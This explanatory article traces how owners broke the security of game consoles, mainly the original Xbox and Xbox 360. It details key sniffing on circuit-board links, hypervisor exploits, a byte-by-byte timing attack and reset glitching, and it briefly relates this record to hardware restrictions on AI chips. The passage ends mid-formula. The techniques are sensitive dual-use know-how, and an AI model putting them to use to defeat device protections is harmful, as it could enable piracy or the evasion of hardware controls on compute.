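# Game Consoles and DRM Hardware Defeated by Their Owners

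## What it means to secure a device against its owner

A game console is a computer designed to run only software its maker approves. Console makers sell modern consoles below manufacturing cost and earn the money back on games, according to *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), conference notes by the firmware company 3mdeb. Makers lock the consoles because copied games reduce the income that pays for the hardware. Owners have often defeated these locks. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), a talk on the design of Microsoft's Xbox One, Chen conceded that hackers had modified every console of the earlier generations to play pirated games. Pay-television decoders and video-disc players contain similar locks. Some Nvidia graphics cards also had one for a while, which slowed the card when its owner used it to mine cryptocurrency.

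All of these are owner-adversarial devices: they enforce rules against the person who owns and physically holds them.

### The owner as attacker

Ordinary computer security protects a device's owner. Someone who encrypts a laptop wants to keep out a thief or a stranger on the network. Much stronger equipment also protects its owner. Banks process customers' PINs in hardware security modules, which are small computers in metal enclosures. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson, 2020) describes how early models lost their secret keys as soon as anyone opened the lid, after which the bank's own custodians loaded the keys again. The main threat was the maintenance engineer, whom a guard was supposed to watch because even a short unsupervised visit could be enough to extract a key.

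The person attacking a console owns it, and can open it at home and work on it unguarded for years. According to 3mdeb's account of Chen's talk, the Xbox One's designers therefore trusted only the main processor chip, because its circuits were too fine for anyone to alter at a reasonable cost. They assumed that the owner could replace or imitate every other component and had already connected something to every pin. They treated data from the hard drive, the flash storage and even the working memory as suspect.

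The designers also required that an attack cost the owner more than the price of about ten games, or some $600. They did not try to stop attackers who would spend thousands of dollars on the instruments that chip manufacturers use. This target is reasonable if the loss at stake is the price of some games, but a console can meet it and still be open to anyone with a laboratory.

Attackers have the advantage of time and numbers, because a vendor has to settle the design before the first sale and every unit then has the same mistakes. Attackers can buy as many units as they like, ruin a few, and wait for better tools. *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (Huang, 2002), a study of the original Xbox, stressed that Microsoft had shipped many identical machines containing the same secret, so one person's success on one unit applied to the rest. Huang expected users to learn, perhaps quickly, any secret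 a vendor ships in its hardware.

In the talk *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail*, Bushing, Sven and colleagues (2010) from the hacking group fail0verflow put sales of Nintendo's Wii at about 73 million. They estimated that Nintendo had built 30 million of those consoles before it corrected a fault in the start-up code. Nintendo released nine software updates in three years, and the group counted eight that existed mainly to close security holes.

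Vendors can respond by issuing updates, revising the hardware in later production, and banning modified consoles from online play. But a hardware revision does not fix the consoles already in people's homes.

### Starting up: the chain of trust

The usual defence is a chain of trust, a start-up sequence in which each program checks the next before running it. The checks use two mathematical tools.

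A hash is a fixed-length number, often 256 bits, that a public formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and for a sound formula nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Comparing hashes therefore reveals any alteration. However, anyone can compute a hash, so a matching one does not show who wrote the file.

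A digital signature supplies that evidence. The vendor generates two linked numbers, keeping one as a signing key and putting the other, the public key, into every console. To approve a program *m*, the vendor computes the hash *H(m)* and combines it with the signing key to produce a signature *s*. The console computes *H(m)* itself and uses the public key to check whether *s* matches. An owner who copies every bit out of the console gets the public key, which can only check signatures. Making them requires the signing key, and anyone who obtains it can approve any program.

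Vendors also encrypt their software so that attackers cannot read it and look for mistakes. Since the console must read its own software, the decryption key has to be somewhere inside. An attacker who extracts the key should be able to study the protected programs but not approve new ones. However, at the first link of the original Xbox's chain of trust, Microsoft used no signature and relied on one secret both to encrypt software and to approve it.

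When the owner turns on the console, the processor first runs the boot ROM, code that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon. The boot ROM reads a second program, the bootloader, from flash storage, decrypts it and checks its signature. If the check fails, the machine stops. Boot ROMs are small, partly because space on a chip costs money and partly because short code is easier to review. The original Xbox's boot ROM was 512 bytes. The Xbox One's is about 64 kilobytes, including about 19 kilobytes of executable code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*.

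The bootloader starts up the memory and other hardware, then checks and runs the next stage. Modern consoles split this work among several loaders. *Bootloaders*, a page on the hobbyist wiki Xbox One Research, lists three stages for the Xbox One's security processor alone, starting with one in ROM. Another loader then sets up the rest of the console.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, starts next. On some consoles a hypervisor runs beneath it, a small program that controls what the operating system may do. An attacker who takes over the operating system still does not control the machine if the hypervisor was designed to withstand such an attack. Last, the system software checks the signature on the game and starts it. The whole sequence exists to prevent unsigned code, which is software the vendor has not approved, from running.

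The console has to check its software at every start. Bushing and colleagues pointed out that the Wii verified much of its software only at installation, so a program that reached the storage by another path ran unchecked. They did not consider the Wii to have a chain of trust.

Signatures don't stop an owner from reinstalling an old version of the software, because the vendor signed that version too. Reinstalling it brings back security holes that later updates fixed. Vendors can prevent this with fuses, which are bits in a chip that can be written only once. An update blows a fuse, and the start-up code then rejects any version older than that update. Vendors also use fuses to store keys. Of the four consoles that Bushing and colleagues compared in 2010, only the Xbox 360 used fuses to block old versions.

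The damage a mistake does depends on where it lies in the chain. Vendors can replace a faulty kernel, hypervisor or late bootloader with an update. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a conference talk abstract, describes how Microsoft made every layer above the boot ROM replaceable and tied each version to changing keys, so that breaking one version does not give an attacker the next. No update can rewrite the boot ROM itself, because it is fixed in silicon. Sony also could not replace two early loaders on the PlayStation 3, because it had encrypted them with a key specific to each console. Even when an update is possible, it repairs only the consoles that install it. Vendors press owners to update by requiring the latest version for online play, but this does not affect owners who keep their consoles offline.

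### Four ways in

The most direct attack on a chain of trust is to read a secret as it passes between chips. Chips on a circuit board exchange data over metal traces that the owner can reach, so anyone with fast enough equipment can record a key that is sent unencrypted. Huang did this to the original Xbox in three weeks of spare time, with a custom board that cost about $50. Later designers put the boot ROM inside the main processor so that a key would not have to leave the chip.

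Owners can exploit software bugs without such equipment. A signature is evidence of where a program came from, but a signed program can still contain errors. Programs read data, and much of it comes from the owner, such as a saved game or the description that a USB device sends when it is plugged in. If a program reserves room for 100 characters and copies in 300 without checking the length, the surplus can overwrite neighbouring memory and redirect the processor to the attacker's instructions. No signature check fails, because the approved program was already running. Vendors can usually patch such a bug, unless it is in the boot ROM, as it was on the Nintendo Switch.

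Glitching, or fault injection, works even on code that has no bugs. The attacker briefly disturbs the chip's power, clock or reset line so that it skips an instruction or executes it incorrectly. *Implementing Practical Electrical Glitching Attacks* (Giller, 2015), a presentation by a security consultant, named authentication checks among the natural targets. These checks are vulnerable because the outcome often depends on a single decision to continue or halt, even though verifying a signature may take thousands of instructions. Electrical glitching is inexpensive and leaves the chip's packaging mostly intact, but it is unreliable, so attackers automate it and restart the machine after each failure.

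An owner can make up for poor odds by repeating an attack. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and the console restarts once a second, the average wait is about 17 minutes. If the attack needs two independent faults in the same start-up, each with those odds, the average rises to a million seconds, or eleven and a half days. An owner, unlike a burglar, can wait that long. Designers therefore try to make each attempt less likely to succeed, with circuits that detect abnormal voltage, paired processor cores that check each other's work, or random delays that make the right instant hard to find. Giller thought that defensive programming alone would only delay a successful attack.

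The remaining route is through vendors' mistakes in using standard cryptographic algorithms, which have themselves held up well. The 30 million early Wiis compared two hashes incorrectly. When signing PlayStation 3 software, Sony reused a number that should have been random for each signature, which allowed outsiders to calculate signing keys with fairly simple algebra. Such an error can be worse than a bug, because software that an attacker signs with the vendor's key is indistinguishable from genuine software.

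In practice attackers combine these routes. For example, they use a key read off a wire to decrypt the system software, then find a bug in it that everyone else will use.

### When does a protection count as broken?

A device's lifetime is the time from its retail release to a stated kind of public break. Published figures can differ without being wrong, because some count a different kind of break or start from a different event. In *Playstation 3 Hacking*, Steil (2010) tabulated how long about a dozen devices had lasted and gave the PlayStation 3 four years. In the fail0verflow talk in December 2010, he instead gave it twelve months, counting from when Sony withdrew the option to install Linux (a free operating system) on new models. He also gave the Xbox 360 twelve months, and readers objected that he had left out an earlier attack on the disc drive that let the console play copied discs.

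Three milestones keep them apart.

- **First public unsigned code on a retail unit.** Somebody demonstrates, on a console from a shop, a program that the vendor did not approve. Developers' models do not count, since vendors build those to run unfinished software.
- **First unrepairable break.** Somebody publishes a break that no software update can close on units already sold. The vendor may still correct later production.
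- **Cheap or widespread use.** Ordinary owners can carry out the attack, either with free software or with a modchip, a small added circuit that repeats the attack each time the device starts.

A device can pass two of these on the same day, or pass the second years after the first. The attack on the Xbox 360's drive did not take the console past either of the first two as defined, because the copied games still had valid signatures and the console ran no unsigned code. It was probably the break that mattered for Microsoft's revenue, and it needs a separate entry.

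There is no obvious cutoff for widespread use. Fail0verflow counted a million users of its Homebrew Channel, a program for launching unofficial software on the Wii. That was a little over 1% of the consoles sold. Microsoft's ten-game figure is one possible test of what counts as cheap.

All dates are publication dates. An attacker may have succeeded earlier and told nobody, so the true lifetime of a device's security may be shorter than the public one, but not longer.

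### Who attacks, and why

Steil, who had worked on bringing Linux to the original Xbox, argued that most console hackers want to run Linux or "homebrew", software that hobbyists write themselves, and that piracy follows as a side effect once a console's security is broken. His best evidence was the PlayStation 3. Sony let owners install Linux from the start, and the console went unhacked for years. Sony then withdrew the option, and hackers broke the console's security within about a year. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* reported that fail0verflow cited the withdrawal as its motivation. However, this is only one console, and Steil himself told the audience that correlation is not causation.

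Readers of Steil's article disputed his account of the motives. One, who claimed to have developed such a hack, said that its purpose had been piracy and that the homebrew label was a cover. Another replied that individuals with no commercial interest usually make the first break, and that modchip sellers follow. Steil conceded one exception in his table, a USB device that a company sold in 2010 to unlock the PlayStation 3, apparently for piracy. Motives are hard to establish, but they affect when a device is hacked less than one might think, because a lock that shuts out both Linux enthusiasts and pirates gives both groups a reason to work on it, and each can use what the other finds.

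Some people attack consoles to learn how they work, or for the reputation. Huang was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he opened his Xbox, and Anderson noted that academics break systems both for glory and to advance the field. Preserving old games is a newer reason, though the evidence for it is thin. In *Microsoft's unhackable Xbox One has been hacked by Bliss*, 3DTested expected digital archivists to benefit from the 2026 break of that console, but this doesn't show that the attacker did it for them.

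Some policy proposals call for hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of an AI chip or its enclosure that verify or restrict how or where the owner uses it. The record of console and DRM hacking helps estimate how long such restrictions would last against a government, because none of these people had a state's resources. If hobbyists broke a protection after four years, a state that wanted the result as much should have needed no longer, so four years is an upper bound on how long comparable protection would hold against it. Hobbyists' failure to break a protection does not show that it would withstand a state. A national laboratory might have needed only one year to open a console that hobbyists failed to open for twelve, and the public record would look the same.

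## The original Xbox: a secret read off a circuit-board connection

Microsoft released the Xbox, its first console, in North America on 15 November 2001, according to Copetti's *Xbox Architecture*. It was close to an ordinary PC. In *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, Steil (2005) listed a 733 MHz Intel processor, 64 MB of memory, an Nvidia graphics chip, a standard hard disk and a simplified Windows 2000 kernel. He attributed the choice of PC parts to a very tight development schedule.

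The Xbox was in effect a cheap PC sold at a loss, so it was worth having even for someone who never bought a game. In slides for a cryptography conference in August 2002, Huang estimated that Microsoft lost $100 to $200 on each console and earned about $7 on each game from an outside publisher. By his estimate, an owner had to buy about 20 games before Microsoft broke even.

### The hidden boot block

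A PC processor fetches its first instruction from a fixed address, called the reset vector. On most PCs that address is in flash memory, a rewritable chip on the circuit board. An owner can replace or rewrite this chip, so Microsoft needed a boot ROM that nobody could swap.

The best place for the boot ROM was inside the processor, but then Microsoft could not have used an off-the-shelf Intel part. In his 2003 book *Hacking the Xbox*, Huang put the cost of the masks alone (the templates for making a chip) at about a quarter of a million dollars. Nvidia was already making a custom southbridge (the chip that connects the drives, USB ports and network to the rest of the machine) for the console, so Microsoft put the boot ROM there. As a result, the start-up code crossed the circuit board unencrypted each time the console was turned on, over a very fast link called HyperTransport. According to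 Steil, a former Microsoft employee confirmed that the developers had thought nobody could eavesdrop on that link.

ROM space in the southbridge was expensive too, and Microsoft allowed itself 512 bytes. The code had to set up the hardware, decrypt a bootloader from flash memory and check it. A signature check would not fit, so Microsoft used RC4, a compact cipher, with a 128-bit key in the hidden ROM. After decrypting the bootloader, the code compared four bytes near its end with a fixed value. If they matched, the bootloader ran and decrypted the kernel, which checked the signature on each game.

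The four-byte comparison was meant to detect tampering, and it could not. From the key, RC4 generates a stream of random-looking bytes *k*, and it decrypts each byte of the file separately:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = *c<sub>i</sub>* ⊕ *k<sub>i</sub>*

Here *c<sub>i</sub>* is the encrypted byte at position *i*, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the decrypted byte, and ⊕ combines two bytes bit by bit. Changing *c<sub>5</sub>* changes only *p<sub>5</sub>*, so the bytes at the end still come out right. Steil concluded that the bootloader had no hash protecting it. The mistake is easy to make, and even Huang's slides wrongly state that any change would corrupt everything after it.

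### Code that the console ignored

Huang, then a doctoral student, received an Xbox as an early Christmas present in late November 2001. He removed the flash chip, read its contents and posted them on his website. Within twelve hours, a Microsoft engineer called to ask him to take the company's code down, and he did.

Huang found plausible start-up code at the address where the processor should have started. It contained a routine that set up the hardware from a table of commands, followed by a decryption routine that resembled RC4. He rewrote the decryption routine in C and ran it on the encrypted part of the flash memory, but the output was garbage. The table also contained commands that the set-up routine did not recognise. Other hackers got the same results, which ruled out a mistake in his C version.

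They suggested that the console might scramble its address or data lines, or that a second processor might handle start-up. The true start-up code might also be inside the main processor or the chipset (the northbridge and southbridge, which link the processor to the rest of the console).

Then another hacker changed the code at the reset vector, and the console started normally. A processor executing that code should have crashed at the first instruction. Huang recorded a more thorough test in *bunnie's adventures hacking the Xbox*, the log he kept under his nickname. He overwrote all four copies of the 512-byte block on the flash chip with instructions that do nothing. The console still started, so the processor had to be reading its first instructions from somewhere else.

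Huang located the code in the chipset by elimination. He ruled out a secret second processor because no other chip on the board was powerful enough, or active enough during start-up. The main processor also seemed unlikely. A custom Intel processor seemed too expensive, and Microsoft was rumoured to have switched from AMD to Intel at the last minute, which would have been hard with secret code built into the processor.

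Huang thought the useless code in flash memory was a deliberate decoy. Steil later explained it as an old version of the hidden code that Microsoft's build tools had included by accident, without anyone noticing. Steil's explanation is more convincing because the cipher in the old code fed each byte into the decryption of later ones, so a check at the end of the file would have worked with it. The code therefore looks like an earlier design, from before Microsoft changed ciphers and overlooked that the check depended on this property. If the tools had included the current version instead, they would have exposed Microsoft's key.

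### Three weeks of spare time

Huang looked at several ways to extract the hidden code. The processor had a debugging port, but Microsoft had disabled it, apparently through a late change to the circuit board. He dissolved the packaging of three chips in acid and found their circuits too fine for an optical microscope. He estimated that a specialist laboratory would charge around $10,000 to read the ROM.

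The remaining option was to record the code on its way to the processor. In late January 2002 Huang chose to do this on the link from the southbridge, which had only ten signals in each direction, while the memory and processor connections each had about a hundred or more. A commercial analyser for the link cost over $25,000 and would not have fitted the console, so he designed a small adapter board. He connected it to a board he had already built for his thesis on supercomputers. That board had an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure.

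The recording mixed hidden code with ordinary data from flash memory. Huang separated them by searching his copy of the flash contents for each captured fragment; any fragment that wasn't there probably came from the hidden ROM. The leftover code, which had been misleading until then, helped him put the fragments in order. He didn't know which bytes were the key, so he had a program try each candidate until the decrypted output no longer looked random.

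This took three weeks, including five days waiting for a manufacturer to make the board. Huang's figure of about $50 a board leaves out his thesis hardware and the use of a well-equipped university laboratory. Steil listed underestimating hackers' access to such resources among Microsoft's mistakes. But Huang estimated that a new design, with the FPGA on the adapter itself, would cost only $50 to $100 to make, so expertise was a bigger obstacle than the price of the hardware.

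Huang took longer to publish the attack than to carry it out. He built the device in late February and then spent weeks on legal questions. MIT's lawyers sent him a letter disowning the work, but his laboratory's faculty objected and published the work as an official memo. Microsoft eventually gave what Huang called a "grudging thumbs up".

### One key for every console

Huang's recording from one console compromised every console then on sale, because all their southbridge chips contained the same key. Microsoft had built the key into the chip's circuit pattern, so changing it would have required new manufacturing masks. Since RC4 uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, anyone who had it could encrypt a new bootloader that all these consoles would accept.

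If each console had used a different key, the recording would have unlocked only one machine, and every other owner would have had to repeat the work.

Huang recommended digital signatures instead, but warned that someone who can record data on a link can also inject false data into it, and that a well-timed change could redirect the processor before any check ran. He thought that moving the boot ROM into the processor would make such an attack extremely difficult, and Microsoft did so in its next console.

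Attackers soon had a way in that needed no key. The table of hardware commands in flash memory was neither encrypted nor checked, since the 512-byte hidden ROM had no room for the code to do either. A hacker known as visor combined this with a mistake in the hidden code, which was supposed to switch off the ROM and halt if a check failed. Microsoft's programmers put the switch-off at the end of the address space, expecting the processor to stop with an error when it ran past the last address. AMD processors do stop there, but Intel processors, like the one in the Xbox, continue from address zero. visor used the command table to place his own instruction at address zero, then made the check fail so that the processor would run it.

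Microsoft had begun development with AMD processors and apparently did not retest the code after switching to Intel. Steil cited this as an example of failing to test the final product with its final parts. The Linux developers were also more comfortable with visor's method because it let them avoid putting Microsoft's secret key into free software.

### The revised boot code

Microsoft responded by discarding thousands of finished southbridge chips and making new ones for a console that hackers called version 1.1. The new hidden ROM had a different key and a real hash check on the bootloader. Since only a few bytes were free, Microsoft built the hash from the Tiny Encryption Algorithm (TEA), a cipher known mainly for being small.

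According to Steil, members of his Xbox Linux Project extracted the new ROM two weeks after the revised consoles first appeared and within days of obtaining them. They didn't have to eavesdrop on the link because Intel's processors still had a compatibility feature from 1980s PCs that forces one bit of every memory address to zero. With this feature active, the processor started at a different address, in flash memory that the owner controlled. The hidden ROM was still switched on, so a short program in the flash memory could copy it.

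The new hash failed as well. A standard cryptography textbook warned against using TEA this way, because flipping a certain pair of bits together leaves the hash unchanged. The project used this to alter one jump instruction in the bootloader so that it led to the project's code.

visor's method also still worked. Steil's explanation was that Microsoft had rushed out the new ROM before anyone discovered it. The chronology is tight, because Huang's memo of 26 May 2002 already described visor's method in an addendum. Either Microsoft had settled the new design by then, which is possible given that it knew of Huang's work before publication, or it failed to act on the warning. It did close a related hole, through which the command table could switch off the hidden ROM early. It never revised the southbridge again, apparently because of the cost, and so every later Xbox kept the remaining flaws.

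### Saved games and fonts

Steil's group found no bug in the kernel's signature check on games, so they turned to the data that signed games load. In January 2003 they had a working attack through a saved game. Several games copied text such as the player's name without checking its length. On a PC this would normally have compromised only the game, but Microsoft ran every Xbox game with full kernel privileges, probably to gain some speed, so a flaw in one game gave an attacker control of the whole console. The group offered to keep quiet if Microsoft would allow Linux on the Xbox. According to Steil, the company ignored them, and they published the attack in July.

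A second attack used the dashboard, the menu program on the hard disk. The dashboard verified every file it loaded except two fonts, and the code that read fonts had a bug. Microsoft fixed the bug, so hackers reinstalled the old dashboard. After Microsoft blocked that version, the hackers switched to a second program with the same bug. Microsoft blocked that program too, but the hackers found a third, which Microsoft could not block because games with online features ran it every time they started. Steil advised searching the whole system for similar faults before releasing a fix.

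Steil put trading security for money first on his list of mistakes. He counted the southbridge ROM as one such saving. Another was programming the flash chips after soldering them in, which required the console to be able to start from an external chip, an ability that modchip makers also used. Steil held that a security system either works or does not, and he called this one a complete failure.

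That standard may be too strict for a games company. Huang argued that an economic or legal barrier can be enough of a deterrent, and pointed out that people kept buying PlayStation games even though cheap modifications defeated that console's copy protection. Microsoft could also bar modified consoles from its online service, which Copetti considered effective against piracy. Steil's standard fits better where even a few bypasses would do serious harm.

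### How long it lasted

MIT's catalogue dates Huang's memo to 26 May 2002, and Coffee (2002) wrote in *GeekSpeak* on 17 June that the key had come out earlier that month. Huang's and visor's methods both let a retail console run unsigned code, and both exploited the hidden ROM, which no update could change. The Xbox therefore reached the first two milestones together, about six and a half months after release. Unsigned code may have come slightly earlier, because The Register's report on the memo, *MIT grad student shows how to read Xbox security key*, already linked to two modchip sites.

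Those links suggest that the hack became practical at about the same time, at least for owners willing to open the console. Early modchips needed 31 soldered wires, later ones needed nine, and some eventually needed none. Owners who didn't want to open the case had to wait until July 2003, twenty months after the console's release, when they could use a USB stick and one of a few games.

The key stayed secret for less time than the public dates imply. Huang, a student working in his spare time, built his device in late February 2002, so the key probably remained secret for less than four months after the console's launch.

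## The Xbox 360: from software bug to reset glitch

Microsoft released the Xbox 360 on 22 November 2005, four years after the original Xbox. A week later, Engadget's *The hypervisor and its implications* (2005) presented the console's hypervisor as part of Microsoft's plans for a "hack-proof" machine. The hypervisor was one of several changes that together dealt with most of the mistakes on Steil's list.

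### What Microsoft changed

For the Xbox 360, Microsoft paid for a custom processor, made by IBM, and put the boot ROM inside it. The ROM was 32 KB, up from 512 bytes in the original Xbox, which left room for a digital signature check. A key extracted from the console could therefore no longer be used to sign software.

icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 1*, a study by a hacker known as Grimdoomer, describes the rest of the design. The processor contains 768 fuses. Microsoft used some of them to write a different secret key into each console at the factory. The start-up code needs this key for its later stages.

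Other fuses count updates to block a return to old software. *Modern Game Console Exploitation* (DeBusschere and McCambridge, 2012), a set of university lecture slides, lists one counter for the bootloader and another for the kernel.

Microsoft also stopped trusting the memory chips. The processor encrypts program code before sending it to memory, using keys that it generates at random each time the console starts, so a recording from one session is no help in the next. Encryption hides data but does not reveal tampering. For the most sensitive data the processor therefore also computes a two-byte checksum of every 128-byte block, keeps the checksum on the chip, and halts if the block comes back altered. Microsoft provided 64 KB of on-chip memory for these checksums, which limits how much they can cover:

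(64 KB ÷ 2 bytes) × 128 bytes = 4 MB

The console has 512 MB of memory. Microsoft reserved the 4 MB of checked memory for the hypervisor and its data, and encrypted game and operating system code without checking it. Nobody publicly showed a way to exploit the missing check until 2025.

The hypervisor was small, at 256 KB. Only the hypervisor could load a program, and it checked Microsoft's signature first. It never let memory be writable and executable at the same time. Games still ran with kernel privileges, as they had on the first Xbox, but this no longer gave them control of the machine. A bug in a game might let an attacker run pieces of approved code in the wrong order, but not add new code.

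### Copied discs

The first public attack targeted the disc drive rather than the processor. The drive checked whether a disc was genuine by looking for features that ordinary DVD burners cannot reproduce, and the processor relied on the result. In May 2006 a hacker called commodore4eva published altered firmware (a device's built-in software) that caused one brand of drive to report copied discs as genuine. To install it, owners had to open the console and connect the drive to a PC.

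The copy had to match the original exactly, as DeBusschere and McCambridge noted, so people who wanted to run Linux had gained nothing.

Microsoft bought drives from several manufacturers, which protected their firmware in different ways, some more effective than others. It spent years responding to altered firmware with updates that overwrote it, a new disc format in 2011, and bans from its online service.

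The processor's protection may also have lasted as long as it did partly because the drive hack left fewer people trying to break it. In August 2009 Domke and Steil (2009) issued a statement for the Free60 Project, their hobbyist effort to run Linux on the console. A reader complained in a comment on the statement that pirates had been copying games for years and that nobody seemed interested in homebrew. This is only a blog comment, but it fits the earlier point that a lock is attacked most when it shuts out both pirates and hobbyists.

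### A bug that lasted ten weeks

For almost a year nobody found a usable bug in the hypervisor. On 31 October 2006 Microsoft released an update that introduced one. *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Anonymous Hacker, 2007) gives a timeline of what followed. The people who found the bug had unsigned code running on 16 November, first tried to contact Microsoft on 15 December, and demonstrated the attack in public on 30 December. They reached the company on 3 January 2007 and gave it full details. Microsoft released a patch six days later, and they published everything on 28 February.

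The bug was in the way the hypervisor handled requests. When a program wants something from the hypervisor, it makes a system call, which is a request with a number. The hypervisor checks that the number is in range, then uses it to find the right routine in a table. The number *n* has 64 bits, which can be split into an upper half *u* and a lower half *l*:

*n* = 2<sup>32</sup>*u* + *l*

The hypervisor checked only that *l* was less than 97, but then used all of *n*, including *u*, to calculate which memory address to read.

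On many computers this would have caused only a crash. But the Xbox 360 has far less memory than a 64-bit address can describe, and its designers used the spare upper bits to select the protection. The processor can reach the same memory location through one address that applies encryption and checksums and through another that applies neither. By choosing *u*, an attacker could make the hypervisor read its table through the unprotected address, at a location where he had already written a false entry. Because no checksum was applied, the hypervisor accepted the entry and jumped to the attacker's code.

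The attacker still needed a way to write that false entry. The graphics chip could write directly to memory, and the game *King Kong* loaded small graphics programs from its disc without checking them, so attackers changed those programs on a copied disc. The console accepted the copy only if its drive had altered firmware, so running Linux this way depended on the pirates' hack.

Grimdoomer doubts that anyone at Microsoft wrote the bug. In earlier versions of the hypervisor, one instruction discarded the upper half of the number before the lookup, which made the incomplete check harmless. The October version had a nearly identical instruction that kept the upper half. He compared successive versions, found other instructions that had changed for no visible reason, and concluded that the cause was probably the compiler, the program that translates source code into processor instructions.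 Microsoft had last supported this family of processors in the 1990s and had less than two years to update its compiler. He has no proof, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, reviewers could have read every line of the source code without seeing the problem.

Huang, who had broken the first Xbox's security, wrote in bunnie studios' *Xbox 360 hypervisor privilege escalation vulnerability* that the new console's architects had executed their solution "almost flawlessly". The official vulnerability record, NVD's *CVE-2007-1220 Detail*, lists the bug as open to "attackers with physical access", who in this case are the console's owners.

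### Guessing a hash one byte at a time

The patch protected every console it was installed on, and the fuses were supposed to stop owners from downgrading. Owners who wanted Linux therefore tried to defeat the fuses.

Owners faced a circular problem, which DeBusschere and McCambridge compared to the chicken and the egg. An owner who knew his console's secret key could prepare an old, vulnerable version of the software so that the console would accept it. But he could read the key only by running unsigned code, which required the old version.

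A hacker called arnezami found the method, and another, Robinsod, built the hardware. Free60's *Timing Attack* explains how it worked. The attackers took the software from the console's 2005 launch and raised the count stored in it to match the fuses. This change invalidated a 16-byte authentication value, a keyed hash that only someone with the console's secret key could calculate. They had to guess the new value, which had 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities.

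However, the start-up code compared the two values one byte at a time and stopped at the first difference. A guess with the right first byte took slightly longer to fail than one with the wrong first byte. The attackers could therefore try up to 256 values for the first byte, keep the one that took longest, and move on to the second. The work for each byte adds to the total, where a proper comparison would have multiplied it:

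- Byte by byte: 16 × 256 = 4,096 tries at most
- All at once: 256<sup>16</sup> = 2<sup>128</sup> ≈ 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> tries at most

The attack needs about 2,048 tries on average, half the maximum. Each try took around two seconds, for a total of 68 minutes, and Free60 reported that runs typically lasted about 70. Guessing the whole value at the same speed would take about 10<sup>31</sup> years on average. Programmers can prevent the attack by always comparing all 16 bytes before giving an answer, which takes almost no extra time.

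Robinsod had released the full details by 22 September 2007, when Hackaday's *Timing Attack XBox 360 Kernel Downgrade* (2007) appeared. The unique keys limited the damage, since each owner needed a modchip and a custom circuit and had to repeat the attack on their own console. After doing so once, an owner could run the vulnerable version, read out the console's key, and switch between versions at will.

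Arnezami at first thought Microsoft could not fix this, because the faulty comparison was in the launch version of the bootloader, which Microsoft had already signed and could not change. Another hacker, tmbinc, replied that the company could issue a new bootloader and blow a fuse that made the old one useless, and Arnezami came to agree. Microsoft corrected the comparison in newly built consoles, which hackers knew by the code name Falcon, but its autumn 2007 update left older consoles open to the attack.

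### The update of August 2009

On 11 August 2009, much as tmbinc had predicted, Microsoft released an update that overwrote the first bootloader in flash memory. No earlier update had changed this bootloader, and Domke and Steil warned that a failure while overwriting it would ruin the console beyond repair. By their figures, about one bootloader update in a thousand fails on other systems. At that rate, tens of thousands of consoles would have been at risk, which may be one reason Microsoft had left the older consoles alone for two years.

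They believed Microsoft wanted to stop a hack they had not yet released, which would run unofficial software as soon as the owner turned on the console, without a game disc or modchip. DeBusschere and McCambridge describe a technique that matches this hack. It replaced the *King Kong* disc with two parts of the console's hardware. A debugging port could set the destination of a memory transfer, but the start-up code disabled the port too early for it to begin one. The management controller, a small separate processor that runs the power button and the fans, could begin a transfer but not choose its destination, so attackers used both to write the false entry. A start-up mode apparently meant for the factory let attackers get around the fuses.

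Every attack of this period that ran unsigned code relied on the same bug and, according to Free60, needed one of the two kernel versions that contained it. Microsoft fixed the bug within ten weeks of introducing it, but attackers were still using it almost three years later because they kept finding ways to restore the old software. Later bootloaders identified the two versions by their hashes and blocked them from starting.

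DeBusschere and McCambridge say that the console went three years without a major exploit after the timing attack. The next big break came closer to four years later, and the 2009 technique falls in the middle of that gap. A fully updated console, though, had no publicly known vulnerability from August 2009 until 2011.

### The reset glitch

By then the hypervisor seemed to have no bugs left that anyone could find. In August 2011 a French hacker called GliGli published an attack on the processor itself. DeBusschere and McCambridge recall that most people in the community had thought glitching the console would be too difficult or expensive.

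Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, GliGli's own account, explains how the glitch works. Every processor has a reset line, and a signal on it normally restarts the processor. GliGli and his collaborators found that when the processor was running slowly, an extremely short pulse on this line caused it to make a mistake and keep running instead of restarting.

The attackers timed the pulse to hit while one bootloader was comparing the hash of the next bootloader with a stored value. On older consoles, a test signal on the circuit board slowed the processor by a factor of 128, which made the timing much easier. When the pulse worked, the comparison produced a match and the console ran a bootloader that the attackers had altered.

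Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details*, by a researcher who later improved the attack, traces the fault to an arithmetic instruction that handled the comparison's result just before the code tested it. In his experiments, the pulse changed that result to zero but did not affect the instructions that tested it and acted on it. Comparison routines conventionally return zero when they find no difference, so the fault tended to produce the answer the attackers wanted. If the code had required an unusual non-zero number as proof of a match, the same fault would probably have stopped the console.

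The Slim console, a redesign Microsoft introduced in 2010, posed two further obstacles. The attackers could not find the test signal, so they slowed the processor through its clock chip, but only by a factor of about three. Microsoft had also split the bootloader in two and encrypted the second part with a key derived from the console's own key. The attackers could glitch the check on the second part, but they did not yet know how to encrypt a replacement.

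The solution came from RC4, the byte-by-byte cipher that had failed to protect the first Xbox. Anyone who knows both the encrypted byte *c<sub>i</sub>* and the original *p<sub>i</sub>* can recover the stream byte *k<sub>i</sub>* and use it to encrypt a different byte *p′<sub>i</sub>*:

*k<sub>i</sub>* = *c<sub>i</sub>* ⊕ *p<sub>i</sub>*, and then *c′<sub>i</sub>* = *k<sub>i</sub>* ⊕ *p′<sub>i</sub>*

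The attackers had readable copies of the bootloader from older consoles and correctly guessed that the new one began with the same code. This gave them enough of the keystream to encrypt a tiny program that read out the console's secret key. Microsoft had added a hash check to this console to catch such changes, but the glitch defeated it.

The first part of the split bootloader did not check the fuses that revoke old versions, so Microsoft could not revoke it on consoles already sold. GliGli called the Slim attack unpatchable.

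### Why one success in four is enough

GliGli's glitch worked about 25% of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

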